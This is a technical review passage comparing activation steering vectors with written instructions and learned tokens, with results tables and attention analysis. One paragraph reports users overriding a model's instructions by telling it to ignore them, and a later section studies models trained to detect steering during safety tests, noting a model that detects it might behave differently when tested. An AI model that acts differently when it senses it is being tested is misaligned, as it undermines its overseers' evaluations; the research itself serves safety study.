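By 2026 some methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte trained interventions to imitate the effect of an instruction. At each layer, their best version adds

h ← h + α × max(w·h + b, 0) × v

where w, b and v are trained. The middle factor lets the strength depend on the current activation h, so it can be large at one token and zero at the next. Training minimises the squared difference between the resulting activations and those that the instruction produces. This version scored 0.871 on the 2B model's layer-20 concepts and 1.120 on the 9B model's, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The improvement came from showing the concept more strongly, and on the 2B model the answers became noticeably less relevant.

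AxBench does not measure whether steering also makes a model worse at mathematics or more biased. Yang and colleagues therefore tested 23 methods for these and other side effects, including changes in knowledge, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. On both Gemma-2 models, any activation method that showed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. That average gives eleven measures equal weight, so a developer who cares about only a few of them might reach a different conclusion.

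The table below shows some of their results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts. The first three columns are changes from the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the gain in overall score remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
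| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Prompt from a fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The RePS vector showed the concept about as strongly as the better prompt, but at more than four times the cost in relevance.

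The ranking also depends on the kind of concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) developed a vector that filters out variation shared with other concepts, such as topic or writing style. Prompting beat this vector on AxBench in all three models, but the vector did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion. With Gemma-2-9B, the truthfulness score was 92.2 with the vector, 79.5 without steering and 71.9 with prompting. However, they prompted with one short instruction but tuned the vector's settings for each concept, so a better prompt might have done considerably better.

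Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on personality traits suggest that asking in plain words works well. On Llama-3.1-8B, model-written instructions, several for each trait, produced a trait score of 95.7 out of 100. At the same level of coherence, a difference-of-means vector reached 30.2 and their own method 96.4. A well-written prompt is still the standard to beat, and most methods that beat it require training for each concept.

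### Adding a vector to a written instruction

Prompting and steering can also work together. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made steering vectors from instructions. They took the difference in mean activations, at the last token of the prompt, between requests with and without an instruction such as "answer in German". The vocabulary entries that Phi-3's German vector favoured included the German words "die", "im" and "dies".

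The researchers measured how far activations usually extend along this direction when the instruction is present, and they add enough to reach that value. If the usual value is 5 and the current activation has 2, they add 3. If it already has 5, they add nothing. The vector is thus meant to reproduce the average effect of the instruction.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the vectors on format instructions, such as writing in lowercase, using JSON or answering in a given language. The percentages of responses that complied, as Heyman and Vandeputte list them, were:

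| | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Vector only | 30.1 | 30.1 | 14.1 | 28.9 |
| Written instruction only | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Both | 78.6 | 76.1 | 63.7 | 86.6 |

The vector captured part of the instruction, but the words alone worked at least twice as well in every model. One reason is that many instructions contain a detail that changes from case to case, such as the exact sentence an answer must end with. A vector averaged over many such instructions can't specify which sentence to use.

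Adding the vector to the written instruction helped noticeably in two of the four models. Heyman and Vandeputte got larger gains by varying the vector's strength from token to token. Combined with the instruction, their single-layer version raised compliance to 83–93%, but the text became less coherent, most of all in Mistral 7B.

A vector can also help where a model tends to ignore an instruction. One model, told not to use the word "step", wrote "By following these steps". Stolfo and colleagues first tried a vector made from instructions to avoid a word, but it made the word more likely. Subtracting the vector for "include this word" worked instead. They also asked Phi-3 to keep its answers within a maximum length, which ranged from one to five sentences. Adding a vector for brevity made it comply more often at every limit.

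### Wording, cost and concepts without a description

People usually complain that prompting is sensitive to small changes in wording. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the fixed template expressed the concept more weakly than the prompt written by a language model and reduced relevance nearly three times as much. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations under different instructions that asked for the same trait. From layer 10 on, these activations differed from one another more than the activations under their trained imitation differed from those under the instruction it was copying. Neither result shows how much the answers would vary across many paraphrases.

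Users can try several wordings in a few minutes, or ask a model to suggest some, and keep the best. Learned tokens are also sensitive to wording. Hewitt and colleagues' tokens worked less well in unfamiliar phrasings, and fixing that took more training.

A more serious weakness is that other text can override an instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues told models to avoid certain behaviours, then had the user tell them to ignore that instruction. On Gemma-3-27B, the suppression score was 0.275 with a written instruction before the request and 0.734 with a RePS vector. The written defence did worse on larger models, probably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. Even without an attack, an instruction's effect can fade over a long conversation. In Xenos and colleagues' five-concept test, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 91% to 71% over 20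 turns with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with their vector. Repeating the instruction might reduce fading, but it won't reliably stop someone who wants to override it.

Long instructions also add to the input a model must process on every call. Sending 500 tokens of instructions with a million requests adds 500 million tokens. If the instructions open every prompt unchanged, software can store the model's intermediate results and reuse them, which avoids most of the computation, but the instructions still take up memory and space in the context. Compressing them into a learned token is one alternative, but it makes sense only for long instructions, since "Answer in German" is already shorter than "Give me a ~german answer".

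The remaining objection is that some concepts have no ready description. A user can often put examples in the prompt instead, which worked well for Hewitt and colleagues on larger models. Like their experiments, AxBench is limited here because each of its concepts comes with an English label. Learned tokens and vectors made from examples could have the clearest advantage over words for concepts without such a label.

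## The case for adding the vector directly

Some differences are easier to show with examples than to describe. A reasoning model may solve a maths problem quickly on one attempt and slowly or not at all on another, and its developers may be unable to say what it did differently. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, made a steering vector from that difference. They sampled 2,048 attempts at 512 problems, separated those that reached the correct answer within a set length from the rest, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They tested the vector on other problems by having DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B continue from the beginnings of attempts that had failed or run too long. The model reached the correct answer in 26.6% of cases without the vector and 66.0% with it. They chose the layer and strength on these same problems,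 so 66.0% is probably a little high, but that can hardly account for a gain of 39 points.

### Choosing the strength, layer and position

Making a steering vector takes examples but no gradient training, and for a simple topic the examples are easy to produce. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) made a vector for London by recording the activation at the end of "Tell me about London" and subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words.

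The operator can set the strength, α, to any number. If the answers are too formal at α = 2, the operator can try 1.5, and a negative value should make them less formal than usual. Written instructions allow only rough adjustments, such as "slightly formal", and different models may respond to "slightly" differently.

The strength can also change from token to token. One rule that Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested sets it to

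c = 12 × (1 − p)

where p is a probe's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how strongly the current activation already shows the concept. At p = 0.9 the strength is 1.2, and at p = 0.25 it is 9, so the model gets the strongest push where the concept is missing. Another method they used, COAST, rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the vector and keeps its length the same.

A vector also doesn't depend on how the model interprets a particular word. Hewitt and colleagues' tokens worked less well in phrasings they hadn't been trained on, whereas an operator adds the same vector however the user words the request. The vector's effect still depends on the activation it is added to, which is one reason the effects vary so much.

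Adding the vector directly requires access to the model's activations during generation. The addition itself takes very little computation, as *On representation steering* points out, but some rules for setting the strength require more. Dynamic Activation Composition, for example, compares the model's predictions with and without the vector at every step, so it runs the model more than once per token.

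### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

A steering vector may have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Tübingen. Braun used Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier research had found that the method worked well on some of these sets and badly on others.

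Braun found that steering was less reliable for behaviours whose training examples disagreed more with one another. In the German example earlier in this report, the two pairs gave differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with their average, (2, 0). Differences of (2, 4) and (2, −4) have the same average and therefore give the same vector, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it.

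The other predictor was how well the vector separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. Steering tends to be unreliable when the two groups overlap along the vector. Developers can check both predictors before steering, using activations they already have.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven prompt formats and found that the resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple an approximation for many behaviours, which fits the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis.

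The thesis alone can't show how common the problem is today, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and choosing between two answers is easier to measure than steering free text. However, newer models show similar unevenness. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Poor combinations also severely affected behaviours that nobody was trying to change.

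### Damage from high strength and long conversations

Increasing the strength can make up for a weak effect only to a point. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards wrong answers to factual questions, and at α = 32, 55% of its responses were incoherent. Much lower strengths can also make responses less relevant, as they did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

The damage can build up over a conversation. To save computation, a model stores each token's attention keys and values in the KV cache and reuses them for all later tokens. When an operator steers every token, the cache fills with altered keys and values. Kang, Liu and colleagues (*Prompt-Activation Duality*, 2026) identify this as a major cause of failure in dialogue, because the model keeps attending to altered tokens while the operator keeps adding the vector to new ones. Their remedy derives the steering signal from what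 a system prompt contributes to attention and controls how strongly it applies at each token. In their tests on personality traits, this preserved the trait and made long conversations more coherent.

A simpler remedy is to steer fewer tokens. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* steers only the tokens in the prompt, on the hypothesis that a model keeps more of its abilities if developers intervene only as much as the concept requires. The extra computation then doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

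### Steering one token instead of every token

Zhu and Zhu tested how short the intervention can be. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector only at the last token of the prompt and, in some versions, at the first few tokens of the answer. They compared steering one token, five tokens, and every token from the last prompt token to the end of the answer, which they call full steering.

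They used four models, Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, on five tasks. Three were about the general character of the answer:

- refusing harmful requests
- responding positively to negative text
- responding politely to impolite text

The other two tasks were about format. The model had to solve a competition maths problem and then write its final answer either inside a box command or in plain text. These are the harder test of a short intervention, because the model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before the final answer.

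For each combination of model, task and steering method, Zhu and Zhu used 50 examples to choose a layer and a strength. They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, where 1 makes the added vector as long as a typical activation at that layer. They chose the setting that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. This score was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for the first three tasks, and accuracy on the maths problems for the other two. They used the 80% minimum only to choose settings, and they show the resulting scores only in plots.

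In the detailed tests on OLMo 3 7B, a short intervention kept most of full steering's effect on refusals and preserved more of the model's general ability. Steering for longer made the model refuse slightly more often but reduced its accuracy more. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

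A higher strength partly made up for a shorter intervention. (Under simplified assumptions, a token that gets a quarter as much attention as all the steered tokens combined needs four times their strength to match their effect.) With full steering, a higher strength added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy.

The same pattern appeared across the other models and tasks, with exceptions. Full steering sometimes gave stronger control, and five tokens generally gave more control than one but preserved less ability. On OLMo 3 7B, steering strengths that faded or adapted to each token also gave more control in several settings, but they did not consistently beat a short intervention on both control and accuracy.

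One weakness of the comparison with full steering is that each strength tested was ten times the previous one, so the best strength for full steering may have fallen between two of them. A finer search could narrow the gap, but probably not in every case, because the advantage appeared in several models and with two ways of applying the vector.

Written instructions did well on positive tone, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that instructions worked better for boxed answers than for plain text because the models already tend to box their maths answers. This is some of the best evidence that a vector can help where a model understands a request but tends not to follow it. But each instruction was only a sentence or two, such as "Respond politely and respectfully", and a more detailed prompt might have worked better.

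These results make it hard to justify steering every token by default. For a behaviour that begins with the first words of the answer, such as a refusal, steering once may be enough because the model then continues from what it has written. This explains the format results less well, since the required format appears only at the end. Other possible explanations are that the model keeps a lasting internal change or that later tokens attend back to the steered one. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also covered only single answers, limited to 512 tokens on the refusal and tone tasks, so a long conversation might still need repeated steering.

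Direct steering most resembles using a learned token when the vector is added only at the last prompt token. Both methods then change one position in the prompt, and the effect can reach the rest of the answer only through attention and the text the model writes. The remaining difference is that the vector is added at a chosen layer, while the token enters at the input layer.

### Training a vector into the weights

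Operators can avoid intervening during generation by changing the model's weights instead. Ackerman's representation tuning, from 2024, is an early example. Ackerman found a direction for honesty in Llama 2 13B Chat, then fine-tuned some of the attention weights so that the model's activations pointed along it. The loss compares the model's activations with that direction, rather than comparing its output with a desired answer as ordinary fine-tuning does. A second version of the loss removes a direction by penalising activations that point along it.

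The model tuned for honesty answered questions about common misconceptions better than one that Ackerman had fine-tuned on desired answers, and about as well as the original model with the vector added at the best layer and strength. It was worse at labelling statements true or false. It also resisted later attempts to steer it towards dishonesty, but those attempts used the direction its training had targeted, so they don't show that it would resist other attacks.

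Lu and colleagues' method trains the model to reproduce the vector's effect on its predictions. It uses two copies of the model, a frozen teacher and a student.

1. The student answers a problem without any vector.
2. The teacher reads the same answer. At every token it adds the vector to its own activation h, scaled to that activation's length: h ← h + α‖h‖d, where d is the vector at length 1.
3. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities for the next token, p_S, closer to the teacher's, p_T.
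4. After training, the student works alone, with no vector.

Apart from a cap on each term, the loss at one token is

Σ p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

summed over every vocabulary entry v. It is zero when the two models make the same predictions.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on four sets of competition maths problems. The middle column gives the best result from the four other training methods that Lu and colleagues tried, which included reinforcement learning and learning from a teacher that had access to a reference solution.

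| Model | Before training | Best other method | Steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 43.3 | 44.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 65.2 | 65.3 |

The steered teacher came first on every model, though it led the next-best method by at most 1.6 points. Its gains of 2 to 5 points over the original models are more convincing, and they show that a vector can improve a model that never receives it during use.

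Steering every token makes sense here because the student needs a correction at each one. Corrections from the teacher given the reference solution weakened as the student's answer grew longer, while those from the steered teacher stayed more stable.

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, added the vector to the model they were training. For each problem they computed

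δ = average activation on the reference answer − average activation on the model's own answer

and moved the activations in this direction at a middle layer while the model learned the reference answer. They removed the vector for testing. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 58.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 62.8% with the vector, over three training runs. Random vectors made the result worse, so the direction mattered. The gain was larger when the small model learned from a reasoning model's long answers, which differ more from its own: accuracy on harder maths problems rose from 18.1% to 33.5%.

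Adding the vector again at test time lowered the trained model's accuracy. The trained weights shifted activations almost at right angles to the vector, not along it as one would expect if training had stored the vector in the weights. So although the vector improves training, the weights seem to learn something else. Chen and colleagues think that the vector supplied the style and format of the reference answers during training, leaving the weights to learn what made those answers correct.

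This use of vectors did not consistently help with writing code. At the layer that suited the Qwen models, it gave Llama-3.2-3B an average gain of only 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues got better results on Llama at other layers, so developers would need to search for the right layer in each model family.

### Permanent changes and optional ones

Changing a model's weights affects its response to every prompt. This works better for something nearly every user wants, such as mathematical ability, than for something most users don't, such as answers in German. An operator can instead add a steering vector for a single request. Users could type a learned token themselves, but they need the operator to provide a switch for the vector.

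A permanent change can also damage unrelated abilities. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used LoRA to train models to detect steering vectors. Half the training data were ordinary instructions, included to preserve general ability, but Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. Operators can reduce such damage by scaling down the LoRA matrices. When the matrices were scaled to 90%, Gemma still detected the vectors, but its GSM8K accuracy recovered only to 33.2%.

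Tokens can also be used permanently. In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues train a one-token prefix, with about 4,096 parameters, to stop models refusing harmless requests that look harmful. An operator who puts this token in front of every request makes the choice for all users, much as fine-tuning does, but leaving it out restores the original behaviour exactly.

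### Whether a model can detect the vector

Researchers sometimes use steering in safety tests, for example to bring out hidden behaviour, and usually assume that the model can't detect the steering. A model that could detect it might behave differently during the test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this assumption on seven models by asking them whether someone had added a vector to their activations and, if so, which concept it represented.

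Before training, the models reported between 0% and 8% of the vectors. After training on 500 concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't trained on and named the concept correctly in 71.2% of cases. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reported 43.3%. None of the seven models reported a vector when there was none. Detection also depended on the vector's strength. Gemma 2 9B reported almost no vectors below α = 1 and over 90% at α = 2.

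The models learned a fairly narrow skill. Gemma detected vectors made by other methods if they pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors, but missed almost all of the others, even at the same length. Detecting a vector also didn't help models resist it. In a test with vectors for wrong answers, all five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often after detection training. This is partly because the original models more often produced nonsense at high strengths, which didn't count as the intended answer.

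Current models without special training will probably not report a steering vector, but they may still detect it internally. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that open models showed internal signs of detection, which their last layers suppressed. Safety researchers therefore can't assume that future models won't detect steering.

A learned token is part of the input, so the model processes it like any other token, and anyone with the full prompt can see it. Adding a vector directly leaves no record in the text of a conversation, so a user who gets an unusually flattering answer can't tell from the transcript whether the operator added one.

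## Can an input token reproduce an activation direction?

If developers could train an embedding to cause the same activations as a steering vector, users could get the vector's effect by typing a token, which would be visible in the transcript. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Akar trained soft tokens that made a small model answer in German about as often as a German steering vector did, but he trained a new set of tokens for every prompt. In theory, an added token and a vector can have exactly the same effect at one point in the network, but their effects usually differ elsewhere.

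### Activation matching step by step

Akar's version of activation matching for German has four steps.

1. Compute a German vector v at each of four layers.
2. Run the prompt through the model, add αv to the residual stream at a fixed set of positions, and record the resulting activations. These are the targets.
3. Put 20 soft tokens after the prompt and run the model again without the vector. Compare its activations with the targets at the same positions and layers.
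4. Send the gradient of the difference back to the soft tokens, adjust them, and repeat from step 3. Akar did this 150 times for each prompt. The model's own weights stay frozen.

The fixed positions are those of the chat-template tokens between the user's prompt and the answer. Akar calls these filler tokens, and they are the same for every prompt. The answer's tokens would make a poor target because they change from run to run.

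The loss adds up the squared distances:

L(s) = Σ ‖a(x, s) − t‖²

Here x is the prompt, s the soft tokens, a an activation at one filler position in one layer, and t the target for that position and layer. The sum is over all filler positions and all four layers. In the earlier two-coordinate example, adding 0.5 × (2, 0) to an activation of (1, 4) gave the target, (2, 4). If the soft tokens produce (1.8, 4.1), the loss is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

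The target covers only the moment before the answer begins, so soft tokens that perfectly match it reproduce only a brief intervention. Operators usually steer throughout the answer, but Zhu and Zhu found that brief steering often keeps much of the effect.

A more serious question is whether one token could replace 20. If the template has five filler tokens, the target across four layers consists of 20 activation vectors. Twenty soft tokens contain as many trained numbers as there are numbers in the target, while a single token contains a twentieth as many. Matching the target's size doesn't guarantee a solution. Activations in different layers are related, so a single token may do better than this count suggests, but it will rarely match every target exactly.

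Most of Akar's experiments used 20 ordinary vocabulary tokens instead of soft ones. A search swaps one token at a time and keeps the swap that brings the activations closest to the target. The result usually looks like gibberish, but anyone can type it. It can't match the target as closely as soft tokens can, because it can only use embeddings already in the vocabulary.

### Matching an angle or the model's predictions

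An earlier method called SSR, which Akar used for comparison, trains the input to reach a chosen angle between the activation and the steering vector. For each layer, its loss is

(c − cos(a, v))²

where c is the wanted cosine similarity. The cosine depends only on the angle, so this loss ignores the activation's length and most of its content. In the two-coordinate example, (2, 4) and (2, −4) have the same cosine similarity with v, about 0.45. If the second coordinate represents the topic of the question, an input could reach the right angle while reversing the topic. Under the squared-distance loss, (2, −4) would have a loss of 64.

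Self-distillation compares the model's predictions instead of its activations. Lu and colleagues used it to train a student's weights to match a steered teacher. The same loss could train a token's embedding instead. The teacher would run with the vector added, and the student would have the token in its prompt instead of the vector. Suppose the teacher gives "Der" a probability of 0.8 and "The" 0.2 at one position in the answer. The loss is 1.36 if the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.19 if it gives each 0.5.

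| Loss | What must match | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Activations at chosen positions and layers | Everything the model does afterwards |
| Cosine | The activation's angle to the vector | Its length and most of its content |
| Self-distillation | Predictions throughout an answer | The activations that lead to them |

Self-distillation seems better suited to a single token, because the token doesn't have to reproduce activations that have no effect on the answer. It can also use a teacher that is steered at every position, so the training covers the whole answer. Its disadvantage is the compute it needs, since every training step runs both copies of the model over a full answer. Matching predictions is probably better if the only goal is to get the behaviour. Matching activations makes more sense for researchers who want to know whether an input can put the model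 in the same internal state as a vector does.

### How attention dilutes a token

A vector added at the current position goes directly into the residual stream. A token elsewhere in the prompt can affect the current position only through attention, which multiplies its contribution by an attention weight.

An attention head copies a vector, called the value, from each token and scales it by the weight it gives that token. If a token's value is 20v and its weight is 0.1, the token shifts the head's output by 0.1 × 20v = 2v, the same as adding 2v directly. If the weight drops to 0.05, the token shifts the output by only v, while adding 2v directly still shifts it by 2v.

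The attention weight on the learned token can drop because the text gets longer. A head compares a query, computed from the current activation, with a key computed from each token. It gives each token a raw weight that grows with how well the two align, then divides each raw weight by the total. If the learned token's raw weight is 1 and the others add up to 9, its final weight is 1/10, but if the others grow to 19, it falls to 1/20. The token's value would then have to increase from 20v to 40v to keep the shift at 2v, but each token has only one value per head, and every later position uses the same one.

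This example is simplified in several ways. The most important is that a new token takes weight away from the others. If o is the head's output without the token, w the token's weight and u its value, then

new output = (1 − w)o + wu

so the shift is w(u − o). With w = 0.1 and u = 20v, the exact shift is 2v − 0.1o. Training could correct for this by making the value u = o + 2v/w, which gives a shift of exactly 2v. So for one head at one position, a token with a freely chosen value can reproduce the vector perfectly. At the next position, o and w are different, and the same value gives a different shift.

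The example also has only one head and one layer. A real model has many heads, each with its own weight and value for the token, and every layer computes the token's values from the results of the layers before it. Training sets only the embedding, so it can't choose these values independently. The example leaves out the MLPs, the rescaling between steps, and the answer itself, which matters because a model that has written a few German words is likely to continue in German even if the token's influence fades.

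Finally, replacing a steering vector v with 2v doubles what the operator adds to the activation, but doesn't necessarily double the effect on the model's output. Even the added amount is sure to double only if the operator steers the current position. A vector added only to the prompt has to reach later positions through attention, as an input token's influence does.

A token therefore can't copy a constant vector exactly. This isn't necessarily a drawback, because Heyman and Vandeputte found that the effect of a written instruction also varies.

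### What a trained prefix can and cannot change

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) finds that a trained prefix cannot change the relative attention an attention layer gives to the tokens of the text that follows. It can only push the layer's output in a fixed direction.

Both results follow from the equation above. If a head gives one word a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, a prefix token with a weight of 0.1 reduces these to 0.54 and 0.36, but the first word still gets 1.5 times as much attention as the second. The prefix comes before the text, so its value vector, and therefore the direction it adds, is the same whatever text follows. Only the size of the shift in that direction depends on the text. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that compute queries and keys, so it can change which words a head attends to.

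Soft tokens can still be powerful in principle. Petrov and colleagues also constructed a small transformer in which a single soft token determines the entire output. Each coordinate of the token stores one word of the answer. With a vocabulary of 10 and an answer of three words, a soft token can select any of the 1,000 possible answers, while an ordinary token can select at most 10, one for each vocabulary entry. In another of their constructions, one soft token sets the model's reply to every possible one-word question.

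These constructions depend on weights designed for the purpose, but Petrov and colleagues saw a weaker version of the effect in an ordinary model. When they started LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 vocabulary tokens in turn, it gave 24,426 different completions. By varying a single soft token instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences in a non-exhaustive search. So soft tokens can produce outputs that no single vocabulary token can.

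Petrov and colleagues conclude that a trained prefix can bring out skills a model already has, and can sometimes combine them, but cannot teach it a completely new task that needs new attention patterns. Fine-tuning the same number of weights can be enough to learn such a task, so they don't attribute the limit to the small number of trained parameters. Answering in German is therefore a favourable case for a learned token, because the model can already write German.

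The limit on attention applies to one layer with fixed inputs. In deeper layers, the prefix has already changed the activations of the text, which can change how those layers distribute attention. A learned token also often comes after the question, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~german answer." It can then attend to the question, so from the second layer on, its value can depend on what the user asked. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, is about whether prompting can change a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily. Its title suggests that the limits are much looser for at least some pretrained models.

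Ordinary training may not produce such flexible models. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested this with a model trained to predict the flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The new task used coins with only two possible biases. Soft prompts improved the predictions but could not make them optimal. One possible explanation is that the model had learned to narrow its estimate around a single bias as it saw more flips. A soft prompt can make the model act as if it had already seen certain flips, but it can't make the model consider only two separate biases. Changing the weights is more flexible because it can alter how the model updates its estimate.

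Petrov and colleagues, like Li and Liang, found that trained inputs at every layer are more powerful than trained embeddings alone, because they can include activations that no embedding would produce. This limit on embeddings is also the main obstacle to copying a steering vector with a learned token.

### When a vector can replace an added token

Zhu and Zhu compared tokens and vectors more directly. Their single-token matching theorem shows that, for one attention head and one query, changing an existing token's activation can, under a fairly mild condition, have the same effect on attention as adding a new token to the prompt.

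Call the existing token t and the added token p, with raw attention weights a_t and a_p. To replace both with a single steered token, one can give it

- a raw weight of a_t + a_p
- a value equal to the weighted average of the two tokens' values

For example, suppose t has a raw weight of 2 and a value of 0, and p has a raw weight of 1 and a value of 3v. The steered token then needs a raw weight of 3 and a value of v. In both cases, the total raw weight is 3 and the weighted sum of the values is 3v, so the head's output is the same.

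The vector that achieves this is

r = [a_p / (a_t + a_p)] × (h_p − h_t) + cz

where h_p and h_t are the two tokens' activations. The first part moves the value to the weighted average. The second uses a direction z that has no effect on the token's value but does affect how much attention it gets, and the number c sets that attention to the right level. The theorem requires such a direction to exist.

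The vector r is made for one query, but Zhu and Zhu show that it also works for many others. The match stays exact as long as the raw weights of p and the steered token, each divided by t's raw weight, don't change. These two ratios constrain the query in at most two dimensions, so a 128-dimensional query can still vary in at least 126.

When the query does change in the wrong dimensions, the error can grow only in proportion to the change:

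error ≤ D × (2‖Δk‖ + ‖W_K r‖) × ρ / (4√d)

Here D is the largest distance between any two tokens' values, Δk is the difference between the keys of p and t, and W_K r is the change that steering makes to the key of t. The query has d dimensions, and ρ is its distance from the nearest query with an exact match. The error also can't exceed D. With D = 4, ‖Δk‖ = 3, ‖W_K r‖ = 2 and d = 64, the error is at most 4 × 8 × ρ / 32 = ρ.

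Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions in OLMo 3 7B on 100 examples, including the normalisation and position information that their equations leave out. They fitted a vector to match a four-token prompt's effect on attention. The error was very small for the original query and grew as the query moved away from the matching ones. Matching longer prompts, or adding the same vector at more positions, generally increased the error.

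The theorem converts tokens into vectors, but reproducing an activation direction with a learned token requires converting a vector into a token. The earlier equation does this for one head at one position, but only if the token can have any value. Zhu and Zhu can use any vector because they add it directly at the layer in question, whereas a learned token's activation at that layer is limited to what the earlier layers can produce from some embedding.

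The theorem is limited even in the direction it covers. It treats the context's activations as fixed, but steering at one layer changes the activations at every later layer. Zhu and Zhu state that it does not establish a match across the whole model. They also give a two-head example in which a separate vector can match each head, but no single vector can match both. In other cases, errors in different heads can cancel, so an imperfect match in each head may still give the right result for the layer.

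The vector r also differs from the vectors people normally use for steering, because it depends on the exact prompt and query. In a test with safety instructions, Zhu and Zhu solved for r across all heads together and found that it pointed in partly the same direction as an ordinary difference-of-means vector. This makes it plausible that a token and an ordinary steering vector have related effects, but experiments are needed to measure how similar those effects are.

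### German answers in practice

Akar's German experiments provide the most direct test. He tested 30 English prompts from Dolly that had not been used to make the vector. An answer counted as German if a language-detection program identified it as German and it did not just repeat the same phrases. The program sometimes missed short German answers that contained English names or titles.

The table shows the percentage of German answers. Akar trained both kinds of token separately for each prompt.

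| | Gemma-2-2B, α = 1 | Gemma-2-2B, α = 2 | Qwen3-1.7B, α = 1 | Qwen3-1.7B, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added at filler positions | not tested | 90.0 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 soft tokens | 96.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 70.0 |
| 20 vocabulary tokens | 53.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 96.7 |

On Gemma-2-2B at strength 2, the vector worked on 27 of the 30 prompts and the soft tokens on 28, which shows that soft tokens can have roughly the same effect as the vector. The difference is far too small to show that the soft tokens were better, because with 27 successes in 30, the vector's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

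The soft tokens on Qwen3-1.7B did much worse at strength 2 than at strength 1 because the model often returned nothing. Akar suggests that the vector was too strong, which made the targets too extreme for the model to turn into text. The vocabulary tokens did very well with the same targets. This fits his explanation, because they can't match a target as closely and so probably didn't reach the extreme values. A closer match is therefore not always better. Akar did not test adding the vector directly to this model, so it isn't clear whether that would have caused the same problem.

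The same reasoning may explain why vocabulary tokens needed a higher strength than soft tokens. If the search gets only part of the way to the target, a more distant target can bring the result closer to the right place. Developers training a token on a vector would then have to tune the strength for the token rather than reuse the strength that works best for the vector.

The choice of loss also made a large difference. These are the results for vocabulary tokens on Gemma-2-2B:

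| What the search optimised | German answers |
|---|---|
| Probability of a fixed German opening | 36.7% |
| Cosine with the vector, last prompt token | 40.0% |
| Cosine with the vector, all filler positions | 53.3% |
| Squared distance to the steered activations | 86.7% |

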